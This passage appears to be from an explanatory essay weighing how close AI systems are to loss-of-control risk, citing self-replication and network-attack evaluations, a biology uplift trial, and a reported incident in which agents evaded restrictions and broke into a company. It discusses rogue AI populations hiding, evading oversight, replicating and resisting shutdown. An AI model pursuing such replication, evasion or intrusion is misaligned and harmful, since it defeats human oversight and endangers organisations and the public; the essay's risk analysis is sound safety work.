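Current systems don't appear to have all four abilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report from February 2026, which concluded that systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But the safety report predates the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents evaded some restrictions and broke into a real company, though they were bad at staying unnoticed.

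The clearest progress is in skills that would help a population to survive. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on separate parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. The best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. If an agent had to complete ten such steps in a row without retrying, a 60% success rate on each step would give it a 0.6% chance of replicating. A 95% success rate on each step would give it a 60% chance, so further progress on the separate parts could greatly increase the chance of replicating. Agents that can retry would do better, but each failed attempt might alert somebody.

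AISI also tests hacking on simulated networks, where a model has to get from an initial foothold to control of the whole system. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. The result is therefore better evidence that a model could attack a poorly protected organisation than that it could defeat active defenders.

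Evidence about biology is more limited. A randomised trial published in 2026 gave some novices in a laboratory AI help and others only the internet. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the full set of core tasks, although it did somewhat better on several individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more. It also measured what people could do with AI help, whereas a rogue population would have to find people willing to do the physical work or deceive people about the work's purpose.

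Nobody has measured whether AI could defeat organised defence, and no ordinary test of a model could, because the answer depends on how many copies are running, what the defenders' own AI can do and how quickly institutions respond. No AI population is close to self-sufficient either. In January, Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a vending machine profitably, which is a much simpler business than a chip factory.

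Most of these results come from the best models of their time, while a rogue population would probably run on weaker ones. In software skills, it may be less than a year behind. The self-replication results date from 2025, so the best open-weight models can probably roughly match them by now. An open-weight model might also complete AISI's network attack soon, if the usual lag between open-weight and frontier models in hacking holds.

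In an afternoon, a rogue AI population can download a model that is better at hacking, but it can't get power stations, chip factories or a million robots that way. So its ability to hide and do damage could improve quickly while it still depended on people for everything else.
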